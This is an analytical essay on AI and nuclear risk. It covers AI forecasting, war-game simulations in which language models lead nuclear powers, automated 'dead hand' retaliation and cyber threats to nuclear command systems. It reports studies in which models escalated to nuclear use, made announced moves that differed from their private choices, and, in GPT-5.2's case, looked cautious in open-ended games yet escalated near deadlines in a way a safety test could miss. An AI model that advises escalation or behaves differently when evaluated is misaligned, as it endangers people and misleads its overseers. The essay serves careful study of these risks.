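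The software's estimate removes the risk of war only if the narrower range is right. If B's cost could still be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, but A trusts the software, A makes the same demand and B fights whenever its cost is below 0.2. That happens 25 per cent of the time, twice as often as before. A can't tell from the estimate alone which case it is in.

The best historical evidence that information prevents wars comes from satellites. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) found that high-casualty disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 were significantly less likely if either state had reconnaissance satellites, and especially if both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they report that states with satellites were less likely to suffer a major attack even after accounting for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

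They attribute this to satellites being an unusually public form of spying. A state that secretly discovers a weakness in its enemy's defences can't use it in negotiations, because the enemy would fix it once it learned of the weakness, so the state is tempted to save the secret for an attack. Satellites keep working even though everyone knows about them. A government that knows its rival can see troops gathering can't count on surprise, and both sides can negotiate over military advantages that both can see.

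The study can't fully separate the effect of satellites from that of other features of the states that own them. Many of these states also had nuclear weapons, which are a reason not to attack them. Satellites also can't reveal motives, as Early and Gartzke acknowledged in an article for the political science site Good Authority shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They thought Vladimir Putin might hesitate because of the size of the invasion Russia would need without surprise, but he invaded anyway. Satellites had shown the build-up clearly, but Russian and many Western experts misjudged how well Ukraine would resist.

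AI would add the most if it could estimate that kind of resolve, which is harder to observe than tanks and easier to fake. Its forecasts would also be less public than satellite images. A government can show a rival a photograph of the rival's own troops, but it can't prove a forecast from classified software without revealing how the software works. In this respect, AI forecasting resembles secret spying, which Early and Gartzke argue tempts states to attack.

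AI also gives states something new to hide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in an online magazine, points out that a state can count its rival's ships, aircraft and even nuclear weapons. It can estimate the capacity of the rival's data centres, but not how good the rival's military AI is or how well it would work in battle. During the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers and then in missiles, although both can be counted. Recent Chinese war games have also included practice in deceiving enemy AI. Each side could therefore know less about its rival's overall strength, even while learning more about its tanks.

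### Using AI to explore how a war might escalate

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation gives an example of the advice that planners might want. Suppose the United States is at war with China and is considering a conventional attack on a naval base on Hainan island. A model of Chinese leaders, objectives and forces might estimate these chances:

- 68 per cent that China attacks American bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons
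- 20 per cent that it does nothing
- 10 per cent that it destroys the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon
- 2 per cent that it strikes Hawaii with one.

If China had already used a nuclear weapon, commanders could ask the model which form of retaliation was most likely to end the war. Peters would treat the answers as one input and leave the decision to humans.

The numbers are invented, but it is easy to see why such estimates would be attractive. A planner who had thought of nuclear retaliation as a vague possibility might reject the attack on seeing a 12 per cent chance of it. But as with missile-warning software, there are too few real cases to test the model adequately, so no one could check whether the right figure was 12, 3 or 30 per cent. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts an adversary's response better than people can. That seems right, but it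 is very hard to establish that AI predicts better.

Planners can also use AI to find possibilities they have missed, without claiming to know how likely they are. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes running language models hundreds of times on scenarios that include a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. The models receive military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, and have to weigh escalation against restraint.

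In these simulations, a state usually uses nuclear weapons first when it is about to lose a conventional campaign, well before its survival is at stake. The strikes are usually limited, and most wars end in stalemate, a pause or bargaining after severe damage. Keay reports that exercises with human players support the finding about first use, but the models had been given insights from human exercises, which weakens this confirmation.

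An outcome's frequency across hundreds of runs is also weak evidence of how likely it is in reality, because all the runs share the same model and source material. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight. This matters for Keay's finding that nuclear use usually stays limited, because leaders who believed it would expect nuclear war to do less damage, so they might take greater risks.

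### Language models as national leaders

The case against AI advice rests largely on simulated crises. In an early and influential experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play national leaders (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the design: eight fictional nations interacted over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions, and each simulation began with a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. Most of the models escalated even from the neutral start, sometimes suddenly, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, but Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results with 12 newer ones.

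In February 2026, Payne, a professor at King's College London, reported a more elaborate experiment in *AI Arms and Influence*. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, a threat to overthrow the government and fear of a nuclear first strike. Twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could last up to 40.

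On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Any nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, in which the simulation replaced it with a move one to three steps higher.

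Eight of the 30 options involved making a concession, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of moves. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all of them to the other models. When there was a deadline, it won 75 per cent of its games, often by suddenly escalating near the end. A safety test that used only open-ended games would have made it look much more cautious than it was.

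### What the 95 per cent counts

The study became famous for finding nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). A game counted if either side ever reached the step called "limited nuclear use", a tactical strike on a military target, or any higher step. Two of the higher steps are threats of a strategic strike, so a game could count without a nuclear explosion.

The 95 per cent figure for tactical nuclear use is often misunderstood. It is a share of games, but AI Frontiers writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which sounds like a share of decisions. By coincidence, both sides also made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95 per cent of games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the signalling figure in its headline and then quotes Payne giving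 95 per cent for tactical nuclear use.

A game counted towards the headline figure if either side crossed the tactical threshold, so the rates for individual models were lower. Claude crossed it in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

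The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that made the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. Some scenarios encouraged escalation too. In the first-strike scenario, the models read that failing to act pre-emptively meant "certain destruction", and in the minerals scenario, whoever held more territory at the deadline got everything. A player trying to win such a game has good reason to escalate, whether or not it would recommend escalation to a real president.

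However, the rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory. Payne also had each model play both countries, and the models' different styles persisted. The models therefore had tendencies of their own, but what those tendencies led to depended on the game.

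### Changing the rules changes the result

Later experiments support the same point. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The players avoided war, even when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. With only a few runs of each version, League and Dawson can't tell whether their results differ from Payne's because the players had no set goals or because they had no menu of moves.

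*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crises written by experts. For each crisis, a model recommended one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models had no opponent and received no score. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a game at the opposite extreme, in which a model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest against a country that can't retaliate. The model is told that its leaders expect to win, and a nuclear launch guarantees victory. Five of the nine models launched in most runs of every version, including those in which their side was already winning comfortably.

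| Experiment | What the models had to do | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country in a game that rewards the more escalatory move | 20 of 21 games passed the tactical threshold |
| Touchent | Advise leaders who expect to win and face no retaliation | GPT-5.2 launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses, with no score | Under 2% of answers for every model |
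| League and Dawson | Lead a country, with free choice of goals and moves | None until one side had to settle the dispute on its terms |

GPT-5.2 took part in the first three experiments, so the differences between them can't all come from using different models. A real military AI adviser would also receive instructions, and these might well resemble Touchent's, because a staff officer is more likely to ask how to win than what the country should do.

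Details that should be irrelevant, such as the language of the prompt, can also change the advice. In the version of Touchent's game where victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate for the English prompt was 37 per cent. Touchent's suggested explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, including fiction such as *Godzilla* and *Barefoot Gen*, focuses more on victims. This is speculative, since no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, but the models did mention moral costs that the prompt left out.

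In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The differences between identical runs are harder to defend. Each model answered each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

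### Are people any less aggressive?

Most of these experiments had no human players, so they don't show that AI is more hawkish than human advisers. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared an older generation of models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to state the team's moves. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds, so a simulated team was a poor substitute for a group of people who disagree.

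Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between AI models are evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also suggest that the models might escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private meetings that never become training data.

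This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't easily account for League and Dawson's peaceful games, since the training data stayed the same when the goal changed. Training data can also produce misleading restraint. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a language model played a version of the Cuban missile crisis 60 times, and 93 per cent of the paths ended in de-escalation. But any model trained on history books has been trained on accounts of how that crisis ended. League and Dawson found similar signs that models were repeating history in their Napoleonic war games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game.

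### Would a leader take the advice?

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that this whole line of research is misdirected, because leaders would never let software make the most important decision of their lives. Politicians are confident in their own judgement, and authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to share power. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The commentary also notes that AI helped choose targets in the 2026 war on Iran, but nobody has linked it to the decision to start the war. It predicts that AI will instead raise the risk of war by misleading overconfident humans.

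These are good reasons to doubt that a president would launch on a chatbot's advice, but weaker reasons to dismiss AI's influence on the assessment the president receives. In *Computer says, "war"*, which introduces a collection of research on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) point out that contractors have reportedly tested systems to predict attacks by adversaries. They worry that leaders will mistake language models' fluent output for careful judgement, which would add to automation bias. Leaders might also use the machine's recommendation to avoid responsibility for a war.

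A leader who has already decided what to do could misuse AI without deferring to it. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of runs. An aide who asks the same question five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), and could show the president only that answer. Human advisers also tell leaders what they want to hear, but a president can ask them why they changed their minds. One safeguard would be to require staff to report every run and the exact wording of the question.

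Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, takes seriously the argument that AI could restrain leaders. Governments have gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration, as well as because they overestimated their chances, and software doesn't have these emotions. Renic objects that AI may give accurate answers to the wrong question. Before NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011, a good model would have correctly predicted a quick military victory, but the country collapsed afterwards. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as enemy body counts and underestimated their opponents' will to continue. AI could encourage this reliance on statistics by making the measurable parts of a war look more certain.

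Experiments with people could show how large these effects are. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 war game with NATO defence attachés and an AI-powered adversary. A more direct test would compare how often teams escalate with ordinary AI advice, deliberately bad advice and no advice.

Such games would also need to distinguish a recommendation from a warning. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game with human players, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. An AI simulation that ends the same way could make leaders more cautious if they see it as a forecast of where a crisis might lead rather than as advice on how to win one.

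## Would automated retaliation make nuclear threats more believable?

Automated launch could make a nuclear threat more believable, because a machine would carry it out even if a leader lost their nerve. If the threat is to retaliate for a nuclear attack, automation should help keep the peace, but probably not by much, because attackers already have so much to lose. An aggressor could also use such a machine to frighten other states out of helping its victim. In both cases, the machine adds a risk of accidental nuclear war.

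### Why threats of mutual destruction are hard to believe

A nuclear threat is believable only if the state could fire its weapons and its leader would choose to. The second condition is harder to meet when both sides have a second-strike capability. A leader who used nuclear weapons over anything less than national survival would risk the destruction of their own country, so the other side has good reason to suspect a bluff. Threats made to protect an ally are even harder to believe. Charles de Gaulle, for example, questioned whether the United States would really "trade New York for Paris" (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025).

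A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is believable partly because a leader whose cities have been destroyed may want revenge. But retaliating would not save the people already killed, and it could provoke further strikes. An attacker might therefore hope that a surviving leader would hesitate, or that no leader would survive to give the order. Automating retaliation could weaken both hopes.

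The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, found little evidence that nuclear threats work for purposes other than self-defence, mainly because such threats are hard to believe. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

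### Tying one's hands and leaving something to chance

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote two classic books on strategy in the 1960s, suggested two ways to make such threats believable. The first is for leaders to remove their own ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

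Schelling's second answer is the "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose two mountain climbers are roped together and one threatens to jump unless the other gives in. The threat isn't believable, because both would die. But if the climber making the threat moves closer to the edge, where either of them might slip, the other may give in to avoid an accident.

A small risk of nuclear war can be enough to force a concession because the loss would be so large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and that B would lose 20 by giving in to A's demand. B should give in if holding out creates more than a 2 per cent risk of war. If A would gain 50 from the concession, it would accept a risk of up to 5 per cent. A could therefore get its way by creating a 3 per cent risk, even though it would never deliberately start a nuclear war for a gain of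 50.

Automated launch combines the two methods, tying leaders' hands and leaving something to chance. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argue that computers don't take into account whether using nuclear weapons would be irrational or ruinous unless someone programs them to. Leaders can also tie their hands by making public threats or by giving officers authority to launch, but a person then still has to decide to fire. The element of chance comes from the possibility that the machine might malfunction. Automation doesn't remove human choice completely, because people have to build the system and switch it on, and they may include a way to override it.

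### What the Soviet "Dead Hand" did

The closest any state is known to have come to automated launch is Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, the Soviet system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the leadership. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio bunker near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The bunker can then operate on its own.
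2. Equipment at the bunker monitors its link to the General Staff and looks for signs of nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the link fails and there are explosions, the equipment generates a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. These rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order. The nuclear missiles then launch without any action by their crews.

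The Soviet Union tested this chain in November 1984. A rocket launched from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual.

Accounts disagree about how much the system left to people. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. But Barrett wrote in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper on accidental nuclear war, that an operator in a hardened bunker would make the final decision, with little information beyond the system's own readings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes three officers in the bunker.

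Former Soviet officials contradicted each other about whether the Soviet Union had automated nuclear retaliation. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) introduces interviews that an American contractor conducted after the Cold War. General Varfolomei Korobushin said that the Soviet system would launch all the missiles automatically once someone had activated it. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous.

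If officers did have the final say, Perimeter automated the transfer of the launch decision to people more likely to survive, not the launch itself. The United States did something similar with less machinery. Blair notes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

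Perimeter still appears to be in service. In September 2026, the Danish news outlet Danwatch used procurement documents to show that Russia had carried out major construction work at a related site (*Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system*). The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) identifies the site as a command centre inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, accepts that there was a significant upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because Russia had never permanently switched the system off. He sees no sign that the upgrade changed how Russian command and control works.

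The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which is strange for a deterrent. The title character of the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* points out that a doomsday machine is useless if the enemy doesn't know about it. Barrett suggests that the most important audience may have been Soviet generals. If they were confident of retaliation, they had less reason to attack first or to launch on warning. On this view, Perimeter contributed to peace by reassuring the generals, which it could do even if the enemy didn't know about it.

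### The case for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that the United States may need an automated system because its leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. A missile launched from a submarine can arrive in about 15 minutes, half the time an intercontinental missile takes, and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six. Stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them. An enemy that expected to paralyse the American response might be tempted to strike first.

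They also consider three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place its own fast-arriving weapons close to its rivals, hoping the shared danger would lead to arms control. They see serious drawbacks in all three and say their main concern is solving the problem of time, whichever option the country chooses.

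Their 2024 article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, describes the machine in more detail. Soon after an election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, find the closest match among the president's choices and authorise that response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

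There is a strong case for manual mode. Choices made in peacetime can't account for everything that matters in a crisis, such as a ceasefire offer an hour earlier or evidence that a third country had fired the missiles. Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear command exercises, so a real attack would be the first time they faced the decision, but they could rehearse it without an automatic mode.

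The proposed American system would also be more dangerous than Perimeter in one respect. It would launch on warning of incoming weapons, while Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions and a break in communications. A false alarm like those of 1979, 1980 and 1983 could therefore trigger the American system, with no officer there to doubt the data.

Lowther and McGiffin propose to prevent this by using several algorithms of different designs, which would all have to agree. If they disagreed, a human would step in. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack and detects 99 per cent of real attacks. If their errors are independent, all three will mistake only one harmless event in a billion for an attack, but all three will also detect only 97 per cent of real attacks. Their errors probably wouldn't be independent, though, because all three would have learned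 from simulated attacks based on similar guesses. And when they disagreed, a person would again have only a few minutes to decide.

### When a surer response would prevent an attack

The value of automation for deterrence depends on how much an attacker has to lose. For an attack that is certain to succeed, the earlier condition for deterrence is simply

chance of retaliation × damage > gain.

Suppose an attacker would gain 70 from a strike and lose 100 if the target retaliated. If the chance of retaliation is 60 per cent, the attacker expects to lose 60 and gain 70, so it attacks. If automation raises the chance to 95 per cent, the expected loss rises to 95 and the attacker holds back, so automation prevents a war.

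The table keeps the gain at 70 and increases the damage.

| Damage from retaliation | Chance of retaliation needed to deter | Expected loss at 60% | Expected loss at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 60 | 95 |
| 200 | 35% | 120 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 600 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 6,000 | 9,500 |

Once the damage from retaliation reaches 200, a 60 per cent chance of it is more than enough to deter an attack. Nuclear retaliation against a country's cities belongs near the bottom of the table, because few conquests could be worth even a small chance of it. A state with only a few weapons, most of which a first strike could destroy, is nearer the top and has more to gain from making retaliation more certain.

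More certain retaliation can also matter between large nuclear powers if one of them believes that war is coming anyway. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is about to launch a nuclear attack, which would do A 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is then 3,000 units. If A strikes first and destroys most of B's weapons, retaliation would do A only 4,000 units of harm. With a 60 per cent chance of retaliation, the expected harm from striking first is 2,400 units, so it looks better than waiting. With a 95 per cent chance, the expected harm is 3,800 units, so A waits.

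This is probably the best argument for a dead hand, but it assumes that switching the machine on doesn't frighten A. If A feared the machine might fire by mistake and raised its estimate of an attack from 30 to 40 per cent, the expected loss from waiting would be 4,000, and striking first would again look better.

### How many accidents the benefit is worth

A small yearly risk of an accidental launch adds up over the decades that a nuclear system stays in service. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one accident in 30 years is

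1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3 per cent.

Automated retaliation lowers the total risk of nuclear war only if it prevents more deliberate attacks than it causes accidents. If the yearly chance of a deliberate attack is 0.2 per cent, a machine with a yearly accident risk of 0.1 per cent has to prevent more than half of those attacks. If the chance of attack is 0.05 per cent, the same machine makes nuclear war more likely even if it prevents every attack. Nobody knows the real figures, but the better deterrence already works, the fewer attacks automation can prevent, while its accident risk stays the same.

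Leaving the machine off in normal times would reduce the accident risk, and Perimeter works this way according to most accounts. If the machine were on for one week a year, and that week were no more dangerous than any other, the risk over 30 years would fall from 3 per cent to about 0.06 per cent. But leaders would switch it on during a crisis, when exercises, cyberattacks and overloaded communications are most likely to produce misleading signals. If an accident were 20 times as likely in that week, the risk over 30 years would be a little over 1 per cent.

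Barrett describes several events that could mislead Perimeter. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the force of at least a thousand tons of TNT. In October 1990, American satellites detected one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear explosion, and the Pentagon took months to identify it. An asteroid alone should not trigger Perimeter, because communications would also have to fail. A nuclear attack on Moscow by terrorists or a third country is more worrying, because it could cause both an explosion and a loss of communications. The operator might then fire at the United States even though it had not attacked.

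Barrett also gives an argument in Perimeter's favour. Some analysts think a dead hand could be safer than launching on warning, because leaders who trust it can wait to see whether an alarm is real. Suppose launching on warning carries an accident risk of 0.15 per cent a year. Replacing it with a dead hand with a risk of 0.1 per cent would save lives on average, even if it deterred no additional attacks. This argument applies only if the machine waits for explosions, so it supports a system like Perimeter much better than it supports the American proposal.

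### Testing an automated threat

No state has made a nuclear threat through a fully automated system, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments to study how people might react to one. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin is still in power. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

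In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, he announced that AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Participants in this version also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

The first study, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 British citizens to one of the two versions. The second, in February 2024, repeated the experiment with about 1,060 citizens but dropped the sentences that said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. This made the contrast weaker and perhaps more realistic, since a real system might have an override. The third, in October 2024, used the second study's wording with 117 members of the British parliament, who read both versions in random order.

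| Study | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | Willingness to cross it | Perceived chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 800 citizens | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| 2: about 1,060 citizens | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 3: 117 MPs | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

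In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the human one. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to Britain's duty to defend a NATO ally and to a belief among some participants that Russia was bluffing.

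The 2025 version of the study also shows the effect of an explicit nuclear threat, with or without automation. Participants in the first study began with a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, and 54 per cent supported using missiles and aircraft. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, support fell to 45 per cent. The explicit threats also made participants more supportive of military spending, so such threats could eventually leave Russia facing a better-armed opponent. Automation did not significantly increase the effect on support for spending.

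The results for MPs are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make people more willing to back down by making the threat more believable. The MPs did become more willing to back down, but they did not think nuclear use was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and therefore more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to retreat.

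Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test either. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs, and reading both versions may have drawn their attention to the contrast. Across the three studies, the evidence that automation makes a threat more believable comes from the public, while the clearest evidence that it changes decisions comes from MPs and the first public sample. These findings are reason to take the danger seriously, but they are too limited to predict what a cabinet would do.

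### Credible threats can serve an attacker

In this experiment, the automated threat is meant to keep NATO out of Estonia during a Russian invasion. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, contrast this with Perimeter and with Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, which are meant to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear attack. If Russian leaders thought the automated threat would work, they would expect to lose less by invading. In the bargaining model, a state that expects to lose less in a war demands more and runs a greater risk of war. A more believable threat can therefore cause a war that would not otherwise happen.

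Automated retaliation also raises the danger if the other side refuses to back down. Suppose Russia has invaded, there is a 60 per cent chance that NATO will intervene, and if it does, there is a 40 per cent chance that Putin will use a nuclear weapon. The overall chance of nuclear use is 24 per cent. Now suppose that automation reduces the chance of intervention by nine points, to 51 per cent, but raises the chance of a launch after intervention to 95 per cent. The overall chance doubles to about 48 per cent. To keep the risk from rising, automation would have to cut the chance of intervention to about 25 per cent, a far larger effect than the one among MPs.

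These figures don't account for false alarms. The machine in the scenario would respond to the deployment of strike aircraft, so it might mistake a training flight for an intervention. The figures also cover only the case where one side has automated its response. If both sides did so, neither could back down once the fighting began.

### Would a rival believe the machine was on?

A government can't easily prove to a rival what its launch software will do. It would also have an incentive to cheat, because the safest way to use such a threat is to announce that retaliation is automated while secretly keeping an override. The rival knows this, so it has reason to doubt the announcement. The experiments avoided this problem by telling participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the claim.

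Partial belief may still be enough to have some effect. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the machine is really on. It expects a launch with 95 per cent probability if the machine is on and 40 per cent if a leader decides. Overall, it puts the chance of a launch at

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%.

The claim has made the threat 11 points more believable, even though the rival thinks the claim is probably false. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could strengthen the claim by publicly testing the system or staking its reputation on the claim. But testing that the system can launch doesn't show that nobody can stop it.

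The rival might also refuse to back down. In the summer of 2025, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's allusion was only a remark on social media, but it shows how trying to frighten an opponent can lead to a countermove.

### Would a leader switch it on?

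Leaders have strong reasons not to hand this decision to a machine. They would lose control over the most important choice they could ever make, and could no longer change their minds. According to Danilevich, Soviet planners thought full automation was too dangerous, and the United States, Britain, France and China have since made some commitment to keep humans in control. Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, responded harshly to Lowther and McGiffin's first article, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and was especially concerned about accidental launches.

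But this reluctance may weaken when leaders fear they are about to lose control anyway. The researcher Jacquelyn Schneider has run war games in which players face a possible breakdown of nuclear command. According to *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an article republished by Reader Supported News, some players gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites. In many games, players who feared a complete breakdown wanted to automate their nuclear forces entirely.

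The games were short and stressful, and players did not have to explain how the automation would work or whether anyone could install it in time. Real leaders would have advisers to raise these questions, and much more to lose. Still, the players' choices suggest that governments are most likely to want automated launch during a crisis, when engineers would have no time to test it properly.

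## Does AI make cyber conflict more likely, and could it lead to nuclear use?

AI is probably making cyberattacks more frequent, because it lowers the attacker's costs and can make the culprit harder to identify. Most of these attacks are spying or crime, and there is little evidence that they lead to war. The nuclear danger comes mainly from attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. A government that had secretly broken into its rival's NC3 might think it could fight without facing nuclear retaliation. If the rival discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

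### Why cyberattacks are hard to deter

As with a nuclear attack, a cyberattack is worth trying if its expected gain, p × G, is more than its expected cost. That cost is the expense of preparing the attack, c, plus the expected punishment, r × L:

p × G > c + r × L.

For cyberattacks, every term on the right-hand side is usually small. Breaking into a network costs little compared with a military operation. The victim may not notice for months and may never be able to prove who did it. Even if it can, few governments would go to war over stolen files, so the punishment is usually diplomatic or economic.

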